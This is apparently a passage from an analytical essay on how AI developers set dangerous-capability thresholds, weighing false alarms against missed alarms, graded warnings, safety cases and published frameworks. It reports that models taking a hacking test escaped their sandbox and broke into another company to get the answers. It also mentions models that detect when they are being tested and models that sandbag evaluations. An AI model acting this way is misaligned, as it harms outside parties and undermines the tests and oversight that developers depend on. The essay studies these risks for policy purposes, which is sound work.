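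They also argue that restrictions delay harm only briefly, because competitors can match the leading models within months. This could greatly raise the probability of danger needed to justify acting. Suppose a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm if safeguards could prevent the harm permanently, but a rival's unprotected model will soon make nine-tenths of that harm possible anyway. The effective ratio is then 2 to 1, and the developer should act only when the probability of danger exceeds 33%, rather than 4.8%. With the test from the earlier worked example (d′ = 1.5, one model in ten dangerous), the best criterion at 20 to 1 would catch 90% of dangerous models and flag 41% of safe ones. At 2 to 1, it would catch 40% and flag 4%.

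This is probably the best argument for a strict alarm, and it doesn't depend on catastrophes being unlikely or unimportant. Its weakness is that a few extra months can help defenders a great deal, by giving them time to find and repair the flaws that a new model would expose. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release, done well, could give defenders this time.

Others reject the comparison with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, and that the resulting models will invalidate any calculation about what AI can't do. If so, society's success in coping with computer worms is a poor guide to how it will cope with AI.

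The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this dispute the "evidence dilemma" and does not take a side. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report also includes findings that support each side. Models often do better on tests than in practical use, which would produce false alarms, but they have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could produce missed alarms.

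### What an alarm costs a developer and its users

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows these burdens in the most detail, but two separate events caused them. In July the company disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers. Astra was not involved. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had done so.

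| Cost | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Computing used to investigate the break-in | The Hugging Face incident |
| Largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | Both |
| Monitoring of training and tests in which capable models use tools | Both |
| Extension of that monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools | The Astra assessment |
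| Delays to parts of Astra's development and release | The Astra assessment |
| Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions limited at first to a small group | The Astra assessment |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts put the cost of the computing used in the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. The break-in caused that expense, so it shouldn't count toward the cost of cautious thresholds. Whether the two-week pause should count is less clear, because OpenAI mentioned both events when it announced the pause in August but in September linked it to the incident.

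OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds a 20% overhead, but only to the activity being monitored, so monitoring takes up a smaller share of the company's total computing. Monitoring can also interrupt work. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is mistaken, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is the principle of acting when danger can't be ruled out, applied to a single computing job.

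False alarms also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the company's programming interface stops. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in a test, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not publish how often Astra refused legitimate requests, so outsiders can't tell how much useful work the safeguards block.

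False alarms may do the most harm to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Musheno gives examples of what such tools can do. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Restricting such a model unnecessarily leaves some flaws unfixed, so a false alarm can reduce security as well as convenience.

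These figures don't come from a false alarm, since OpenAI concluded that Astra really was over the threshold. But the same safeguards on a safe model would impose similar burdens without preventing any harm, so the figures are a reasonable guide to the burden of a false alarm about a model like Astra. Such an alarm would probably mean weeks of delay, a noticeable computing bill and an unknown amount of blocked work. That is a heavy burden for a company, but small next to the $10 billion to $100 billion catastrophes that Karnofsky has in mind.

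### GPT-2 and the price of crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. The company published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam. Headline writers turned this into a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but OpenAI had called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

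In August two recent graduates released a replica of GPT-2 that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse". People have cited GPT-2 as a false alarm ever since.

GPT-2 is an odd example of a capability threshold, because OpenAI had not defined a level of danger that the model might cross. But OpenAI did act as if the model might be dangerous, and the feared wave of abuse did not follow its release. As a direct result of OpenAI's caution, researchers who wanted the full model waited about nine months for it. The replica also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that withholding a model may delay others by only months.

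Critics usually raise a different concern, that people will ignore the next warning. Some AI researchers did accuse OpenAI of seeking publicity over GPT-2 in 2019. But ridicule at the time doesn't show that anyone later dismissed a warning because of GPT-2, and the reaction to more recent warnings seems inconsistent with a lasting loss of trust. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the debate took on "an edge of panic", according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, which argues against ever-tighter limits on access. Trust might still have been higher without GPT-2. Alarm fatigue, in which people respond more weakly after many needless alarms, also comes from repetition, so we can't judge from one episode what twenty would do.

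A company's warning about its own model is also an advertisement for the model's capabilities, so outsiders have reason to want evidence. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, writing in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the code or logs that others would need to check the result. They called for independent evaluation of such claims. Independent evaluation would also help with warnings of danger, and a developer could seek it while keeping its safeguards on.

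### When the proof is the disaster

Waiting for evidence works well for harms that are frequent and small, because the first cases reveal the problem while there is still time to limit it. A rare catastrophe has no such early cases, and years without one can be almost no evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 1% chance each year of leading to a catastrophe. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only to 9.9%, and after ten years it is still about 9.1%.

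Narayanan and Kapoor argue against putting numbers on such risks at all, because the data is lacking. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they wrote of the danger from human-level AI in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* (quoted by Casper and colleagues). This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that the probability is 10%, but it applies equally to a developer who stays silent, because silence makes sense only if the probability is low enough. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the marginal-risk framework, which can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

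Supporters of a strict alarm can answer that a developer can demonstrate a dangerous ability in a controlled test, without waiting for someone to die. OpenAI did this with Astra before any public release, in the 25 days between its preliminary assessment and its conclusion. It also tightened its safeguards in the meantime, so it was not relying on strict proof alone.

This answer is strongest for hacking, where a model can carry out the dangerous task on a copy of the target. But even a hacking test can do damage. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking one with their normal safeguards switched off. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on them either, because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what they could do. For biological weapons the answer mostly fails, because developers can safely use only proxy tasks, and stronger evidence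 would in practice require an attack.

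## The case for graded warnings instead of a single line

If a developer issues a warning only when the probability of danger exceeds 5%, it gives the same warning about a model at 6% as about one at 90%. It also gives no warning about a model at 4%, just as it would for one that is almost certainly harmless. People who favour graded warnings think this discards much of what the tests have found. They want the developer to report how likely and how serious the danger is, and to strengthen its safeguards as either rises.

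An alarm is worth sounding when q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). This rule supports graded warnings because it applies to each safeguard separately. The table gives illustrative figures for three safeguards.

| Measure | Net cost if the model is safe | Net benefit if the model is dangerous | Probability of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Limits on who may use the model | 5 | 45 | 10% |
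| Pause in development | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| All three together | 36 | 124 | 22.5% |

If the benefits of the three measures simply add together, a developer with a single alarm that triggers all three should set it to go off at 22.5%. The developer then doesn't monitor a model at 15%, although the expected benefit of monitoring it is more than eight times the expected cost. At 30%, the alarm also makes the developer pause work on the model, even though the pause does more harm than good.

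### Alarms with more than two states

In 1988, the psychologist Robert Sorkin and two colleagues studied a graded alarm called a "likelihood alarm display," which gave operators the rough probability of a dangerous condition instead of only indicating whether a detector had gone off. Volunteers did a continuous tracking task while watching for signals with the help of an automatic monitor. The experiments suggested that likelihood information could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and make better decisions without adding much to their workload.

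The same approach works with the capability test from the earlier worked example, where d′ = 1.5 and one model in ten is dangerous. A developer could use both the lenient and the strict criterion from that example, and give an amber warning to models that score between them.

| Warning | Dangerous models, out of 100 | Safe models, out of 900 | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 24 | 12 | 66% |
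| Amber | 66 | 360 | 15.5% |
| Green | 10 | 528 | 1.9% |

A single lenient alarm would sound for all 462 models in the top two rows and be correct for about one in five. With two criteria, the developer can separate the 36 most worrying models from the rest. It can then monitor and limit access to the amber models, and pause work only on the red ones. In the illustrative figures above, the net benefit is about 60% greater than with the best single alarm that triggers all three measures.

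Graded warnings don't make the test more accurate, and ten dangerous models still get a green rating. The gain also disappears if staff stop taking amber warnings seriously, as they may well do when more than five in six are false. The developer would then act only on red warnings and miss 76 of the 100 dangerous models, far more than with the lenient alarm.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic came to favour a graded approach after two and a half years of using fixed thresholds. When it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it wrote that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but that it could not tell whether they had passed it (Anthropic, 2026). It called this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not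 make a strong case that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question.

Anthropic could tolerate this uncertainty for its own safeguards, because it added them anyway. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for asking others to make large sacrifices.

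Version 3 therefore introduced risk reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. In each report, the company describes what its models can do, the specific ways they might cause harm and the protections in place. It explains how these fit together and assesses the overall risk. It also discusses any gaps between its own protections and those it thinks the whole industry should have.

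Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold covers only the model's abilities. A risk report also covers the safeguards, so it could show that a very capable model poses a low risk, or that the risk has risen without any new model because attackers found a way around the filters. Anthropic publishes these reports on a schedule, so it has to describe the risk even when no model has newly crossed a threshold.

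A report also lets readers apply their own criterion. If a company puts the probability of danger at 3%, someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm will accept the model without safeguards, while someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad will not. To make this possible, the report has to include a probability, or something close to one, because a verdict of "low" might mean 4% or 0.1%.

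The obvious weakness is that Anthropic assesses itself. In certain circumstances, the policy requires a public review by outside experts, who must have no major conflicts of interest and must see the report with few or no redactions. When Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models required such a review, though the company was running pilots.

### Limits on risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a more formal way to relate safeguards to harm. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. One such threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

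Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry has a graded scheme with a firm upper limit. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

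Under a risk threshold, the safeguards a model needs depend on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to a catastrophe, and a dangerous model without safeguards would have a 1% chance per year of causing one. A model with a 1% probability of being dangerous just meets the limit with no safeguards. At 10%, the safeguards must prevent 90% of catastrophes, and at 60% they must prevent more than 98%.

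Nobody knows whether the 1% figure is right. If the true figure is 10%, the model with a 10% probability of being dangerous needs safeguards that prevent 99% of catastrophes. If it is 0.1%, the same model needs no safeguards. Koessler and her co-authors acknowledge this problem, and they warn that a company facing a limit on estimated risk has a reason to produce low estimates.

Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could cause harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over that limit. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly relies on to make decisions. Deciding on the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it faces is tolerable.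 The researchers think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the limit.

### Making the developer prove safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. With an ordinary capability threshold, a developer can proceed unless something triggers the alarm, but a developer that needs a safety case can't proceed until it has made a convincing argument. That argument may be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the safeguards are good enough for a model that has one.

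OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI aspired to make these documents full safety cases, but acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

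Even a careful safety case can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose one depends on five independent claims, for example that the filters work, that nobody can steal the model and that monitors would catch an attack in progress. If the developer is 95% sure of each claim, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true. To get the remaining doubt below 5%, it would have to be about 99% sure of each. The model may still be safe if one of the claims is false, but the developer can no longer use the safety case to show that.

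Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve their models. Westover expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A strict auditor, by contrast, could never pass a sufficiently capable model, because nobody could make a compelling case for it.

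Westover also thinks that safety cases would slow companies down too late, because thieves can steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building one, even if its developer never releases it. As a stopgap, Westover would prefer fixed restrictions, such as forbidding companies to use models less than six months old for AI research. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to detect danger, so it can't produce a missed alarm in the usual sense, but it also holds back safe models. *Safety-case-based pacing* still treats risk assessment as important for deciding how fast to go. The disagreement is about whether assessments are reliable enough yet to decide if a developer may proceed.

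### Screening first and confirming later

A developer can also decide in two stages, following a cheap screening test with a better one. Suppose it starts with the lenient test from the worked example, which has a sensitivity of 90% and flags 41% of safe models. It then gives the flagged models a second test, which also has a sensitivity of 90% but flags only 10% of safe models, and sounds the alarm only if the second test flags them too. If the two tests make their errors independently, the overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the false alarm rate is 0.41 × 0.1, or about 4%.

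| Per 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous | First test alone | Both tests | Second test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Safe models flagged | 372 | 37 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 19% | 69% | 50% |
| Second tests needed | 0 | 462 | 1,000 |
| Loss, if a miss costs 20 times a false alarm | 572 | 417 | 290 |

Confirmation raises the share of alarms that are true from about one in five to just over two in three, but the developer now misses 19 dangerous models instead of 10. If a miss is more than about 37 times as bad as a false alarm, the nine extra misses outweigh the false alarms avoided, and the developer should act on the first test.

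The last column shows that much of the improvement comes from the second test being better (its d′ is about 2.6) rather than from having two tests. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, a developer with the resources would do best to skip the screening and give every model the second test. Screening saves 538 of those tests but adds 127 units of loss, so it is worthwhile only if each second test costs more than about a quarter as much as a false alarm. A study in which novices spend months in a laboratory might well cost that much, but an automated benchmark probably would not.

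These figures also assume that the tests don't share errors, and AI tests easily could. Suppose half of the 372 safe models that passed the first test did so because similar questions were in their training data, and the second test draws on the same material. Those 186 models pass again. The second test clears nine-tenths of the others, which leaves about 205 false alarms instead of 37, and the share of alarms that are true falls from 69% to 28%. A good confirmation test should therefore be a different kind of test from the first, such as a practical task after a written exam.

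Confirmation also takes time. By the time Anthropic finished its laboratory studies, more powerful models were already available. A developer can reduce the danger of waiting by adding less burdensome safeguards after the first test and more burdensome ones after the second, much as OpenAI tightened security while it was still assessing Astra.

### Whether grades weaken a promise

The main worry about graded warnings is that it is hard to tell when a company has broken its promise. Everyone can see when a company fails to stop at a line it had promised not to cross. But a company that promises only to weigh the risks and respond in proportion can judge at each stage that the risk has risen only a little and that slightly better monitoring will do. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy gives some grounds for this worry. Anthropic had wanted its original policy to force it to treat safeguards as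 requirements for releasing a model, but in version 3 it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

In its defence, Anthropic says some of its old promises might have been impossible to keep. It cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

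It also relies on publicity to keep up the pressure. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. It compared its automated system with the results of bounties that ran from April to September, and announced in October that it had met the goal almost three months early. This shows the company can carry out a voluntary plan and report on it. But Anthropic assessed its own results, and they are weak evidence of what would happen if a goal required it to hold back a profitable model.

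A better reply to the objection is that a single line forces a company to act only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and in the zone of ambiguity the company itself decides. Grades can also be binding, as the upper limit in the British nuclear scheme is. Leaving the company free to choose both the grade and the response is what weakens a promise. A developer could commit in advance to a response for each grade and let outsiders assign the grade. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), goes some way towards this. It calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

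OpenAI wants AI companies to adopt common graded thresholds. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for common standards on when development should slow or stop, with obligations "proportionate to capabilities and risks". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show, as in a safety case, that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

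Sharing the thresholds would deal with the risk that a careful company falls behind its rivals. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI did suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems fair for limits that can always be loosened, but less so for the demand for proof of safeguards, which could stop a company if someone independent judged the proof.

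OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Companies could compare their models on this scale much more easily than on their separate tests for dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such metric. The post quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. Like computing power, though, perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. OpenAI's figures are for base models, before the further training that turns them into products, so a company could greatly improve a model's hacking skills afterwards without changing its score.

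## How published safety frameworks choose between the two errors

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its safety framework what error rates it would accept when testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest, promising to invest in tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are true, also called positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. OpenAI gives no figure for either and doesn't explain which it would sacrifice if a test couldn't deliver both.

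Readers can still infer much about how these companies weigh the two errors from the rules they set themselves. The severity of the named capability determines where the threshold lies. The criterion for an alarm depends on what counts as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, what the company does when the evidence is unclear, and how large a buffer it keeps. The testing schedule affects how long a dangerous model can go unnoticed. Most of these rules leave room for judgement, so who decides also matters.

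The rule for unclear evidence can matter more than all of a policy's other rules. In the earlier worked example, 426 of 1,000 models scored between the lenient criterion and the strict one. Two companies could use the same test and the same definition of danger, and their policies could differ only in the sentence that covers those models. A company that sounds the alarm for them catches 90% of the dangerous models, while a company that doesn't catches only 24%.

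### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, works differently.

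| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity (weapons threshold for novices)** | Significant help with making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Significant help with a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
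| **Evidence of crossing** | Failure to show that the model is far enough below | The company's own finding, explained in a public report | Pre-set scores on automated tests, plus "holistic judgment" |
| **Unclear evidence** | Act as though the model has crossed | Publish the reasoning and the remaining risk | An internal group decides, and can order more research |
| **Buffer** | Model must be unlikely to cross without surprising advances in enhancing it | No number | No number, but test results count as a lower bound on ability |
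| **Retesting** | After fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis of much more capable models | Before each major release, and during development if forecasts warrant it |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and a trust if the case depends on rivals' risks | Company leadership, advised by the internal group and overseen by a board committee |

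Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, so an unclear case led to an automatic upgrade. In version 3.4, an unclear case leads to a published argument instead. Anthropic now considers its threshold for automated AI research met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, so the threshold isn't met when the company can't tell. The sections on thresholds and risk reports have no equivalent of the old "act as though" rule. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety once a model crosses a threshold, but it won't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what rivals do.

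The threshold definitions contain part of the evidence standard. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) covers models that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting, catastrophic effects. For automated research, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It need only be plausible that automation is largely responsible, but further acceleration must seem likely. If "plausible" means at least 10% and "likely" means more than 50%, "plausible" suits someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, while "likely" suits someone who considers them equally bad. The word "expect" also allows an alarm before any model has crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it that way in November 2026,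 when it found the threshold met based on future models.

OpenAI's process resembles the two-stage screening described earlier. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If a model stays below these scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group may clear it. Otherwise, the group can declare that the model has crossed the capability threshold or order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. The process's sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how low OpenAI sets the indicative scores, which the framework doesn't list.

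OpenAI has been more cautious in practice than in its written framework. It added safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra because it could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold, though its rules for deciding whether a model has crossed one don't require this. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. If a model may be deliberately underperforming on tests, OpenAI also promises to either find a way to overcome this or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability. But a company can drop a practice more easily than a written promise, so Anthropic's 2025 wording gave outsiders a better guarantee against missed alarms than OpenAI's good record does.

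### When the promised response is a halt

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

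OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical before it announced that it would revise the framework, and it later declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition. In between, it paused only the work that didn't meet its new security rules. OpenAI can argue that it no longer had to halt because it had specified the missing safeguards in August. A stricter reader would answer that the framework called for a complete stop until those standards existed, and that OpenAI kept working while it wrote them.

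A complete stop would also have made a false alarm far more disruptive. If OpenAI had expected to halt all work on Astra, it would have had a strong reason to wait for better evidence before saying anything. Because a milder response was available, it could raise the alarm based on a few days of preliminary results. Promising a severe response can therefore make missed alarms more likely, even though it seems cautious.

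The two companies also define severity differently for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets one of OpenAI's tests for Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Three months at that speed would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace, so OpenAI would confirm that a model had crossed the threshold only after much of the acceleration had happened. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier sign, a research agent with superhuman ability. Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace, and it can act on an expected doubling before observing one.

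OpenAI and Anthropic both compare some dangerous abilities with a fixed point in the past, so the baseline doesn't rise with each new release. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the AI of 2023. Rivals can still affect what happens after an alarm, because OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

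### Who makes the decision

At both companies, executives make the final decision. They know that their company would bear most of the harm from a false alarm, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed one. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for society, but the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss and all the harm from a false alarm. For the company, a miss is then only twice as bad as a false alarm, so it would wait until the chance of danger reached 33%, while society would want it to act at 4.8%.

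Anthropic has added some checks on this. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they can expose a missed alarm but probably not prevent one. Anthropic wants to move towards completing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

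Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's November finding was about future models, so it doesn't clearly meet the first condition.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind builds its buffer into the test. Its 2025 framework described "early warning evaluations", each with an alert score that a model should reach before it crosses the dangerous capability threshold. The company sets this score low enough that a model below it shouldn't cross the threshold before the next round of testing. A company that tests half as often needs a larger buffer, because it has to allow for twice as much progress between tests. An alert is a reason to look more closely and prepare, and doesn't mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

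Meta's 2025 framework set a much stricter condition for its highest level, Critical, at which the company would stop development. The model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Meta therefore had to establish both that the model would make the attack possible and that nothing else would. If Meta were 80% sure that a model would enable an attack, and 50% sure that no other tool could do so, it would be only 40% sure that the model was Critical. The condition also becomes harder to meet as similar models spread, even if the danger stays the same. Meta also had a lower level, at which it would hold back the release of models that gave significant help without making the attack possible.

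xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published actual numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons, and lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty. Anyone can check such a rule, which is a real advantage over "holistic judgment". But these figures measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, and tell us little about how dangerous it would be without them. The 1 in 20 limit may also be less safe than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

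### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a numerical buffer. Its tests were supposed to trigger an alarm while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If the company retested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that narrowly avoided triggering the alarm at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next.

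In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques weren't "capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. Its later policy replaced the number with a judgement about how far below the threshold a model was.

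Anthropic's decision to drop a number it couldn't measure is understandable. A buffer of six times effective compute is useful only if someone knows how ability grows with effective compute, and sudden jumps in ability would make any such figure misleading. But without the number, outsiders can't tell whether the margin has shrunk. A company that can't measure its buffer should probably keep a larger one, because it is less certain how far its models are from being dangerous, but a purely verbal standard doesn't require it to.

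At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late and said the extra time had improved elicitation. If a model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any point between tests, the average wait for the next test rises from a month and a half to three months. Better tests can make up for this delay only if the rushed ones were poor. If each test is an independent chance to catch a dangerous model, a test every three months that catches two-thirds of them finds them just as soon, on average, as a perfect test every six months.

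That assumption overstates the benefit of frequent testing, because testers who miss an ability through poor prompting will probably miss it again three months later with the same methods. Anthropic also kept a separate trigger for models with four times the effective compute, so testers would not have to wait six months to evaluate a big new model. On balance, the change looks reasonable if Anthropic used the extra time to improve elicitation.

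A fixed buffer also gives less warning as progress speeds up. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example where effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. At double the pace, which Anthropic calculates as 81-fold growth in a year, it would last about five months. A company that tested only every six months could then pass through the whole buffer between tests.

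### Corrected lines and moved lines

When a company changes a threshold that its models are approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because the threshold was badly set or because it was inconvenient. It helps to ask whether current models might have crossed the old threshold, and whether the company still takes the precautions that crossing it would have required.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set an automated research threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later it released version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The corresponding threshold in version 3.4 is much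 higher, requiring either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or a doubling in the pace of progress.

The change can be read as a correction that replaced a vague comparison to a junior employee with a threshold closer to the actual danger, which is progress too fast for people to control. Anthropic also kept some of the precautions. If a model had crossed the old threshold, the company would have had to make the case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, and it had already begun publishing reports on sabotage by its models. The new threshold for misaligned systems also applies to less capable models.

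The change can be read as a retreat, because Anthropic raised the threshold from the work of one junior researcher to that of the entire research staff just when it was struggling to show that its models were below the old threshold. Under the "act as though" rule, slightly more doubt would have required Anthropic to treat the old threshold as crossed. The change probably lifted few precautions immediately, but it removed an alarm that was close to going off. Anthropic seems aware of the gap this left, because version 3.4 suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

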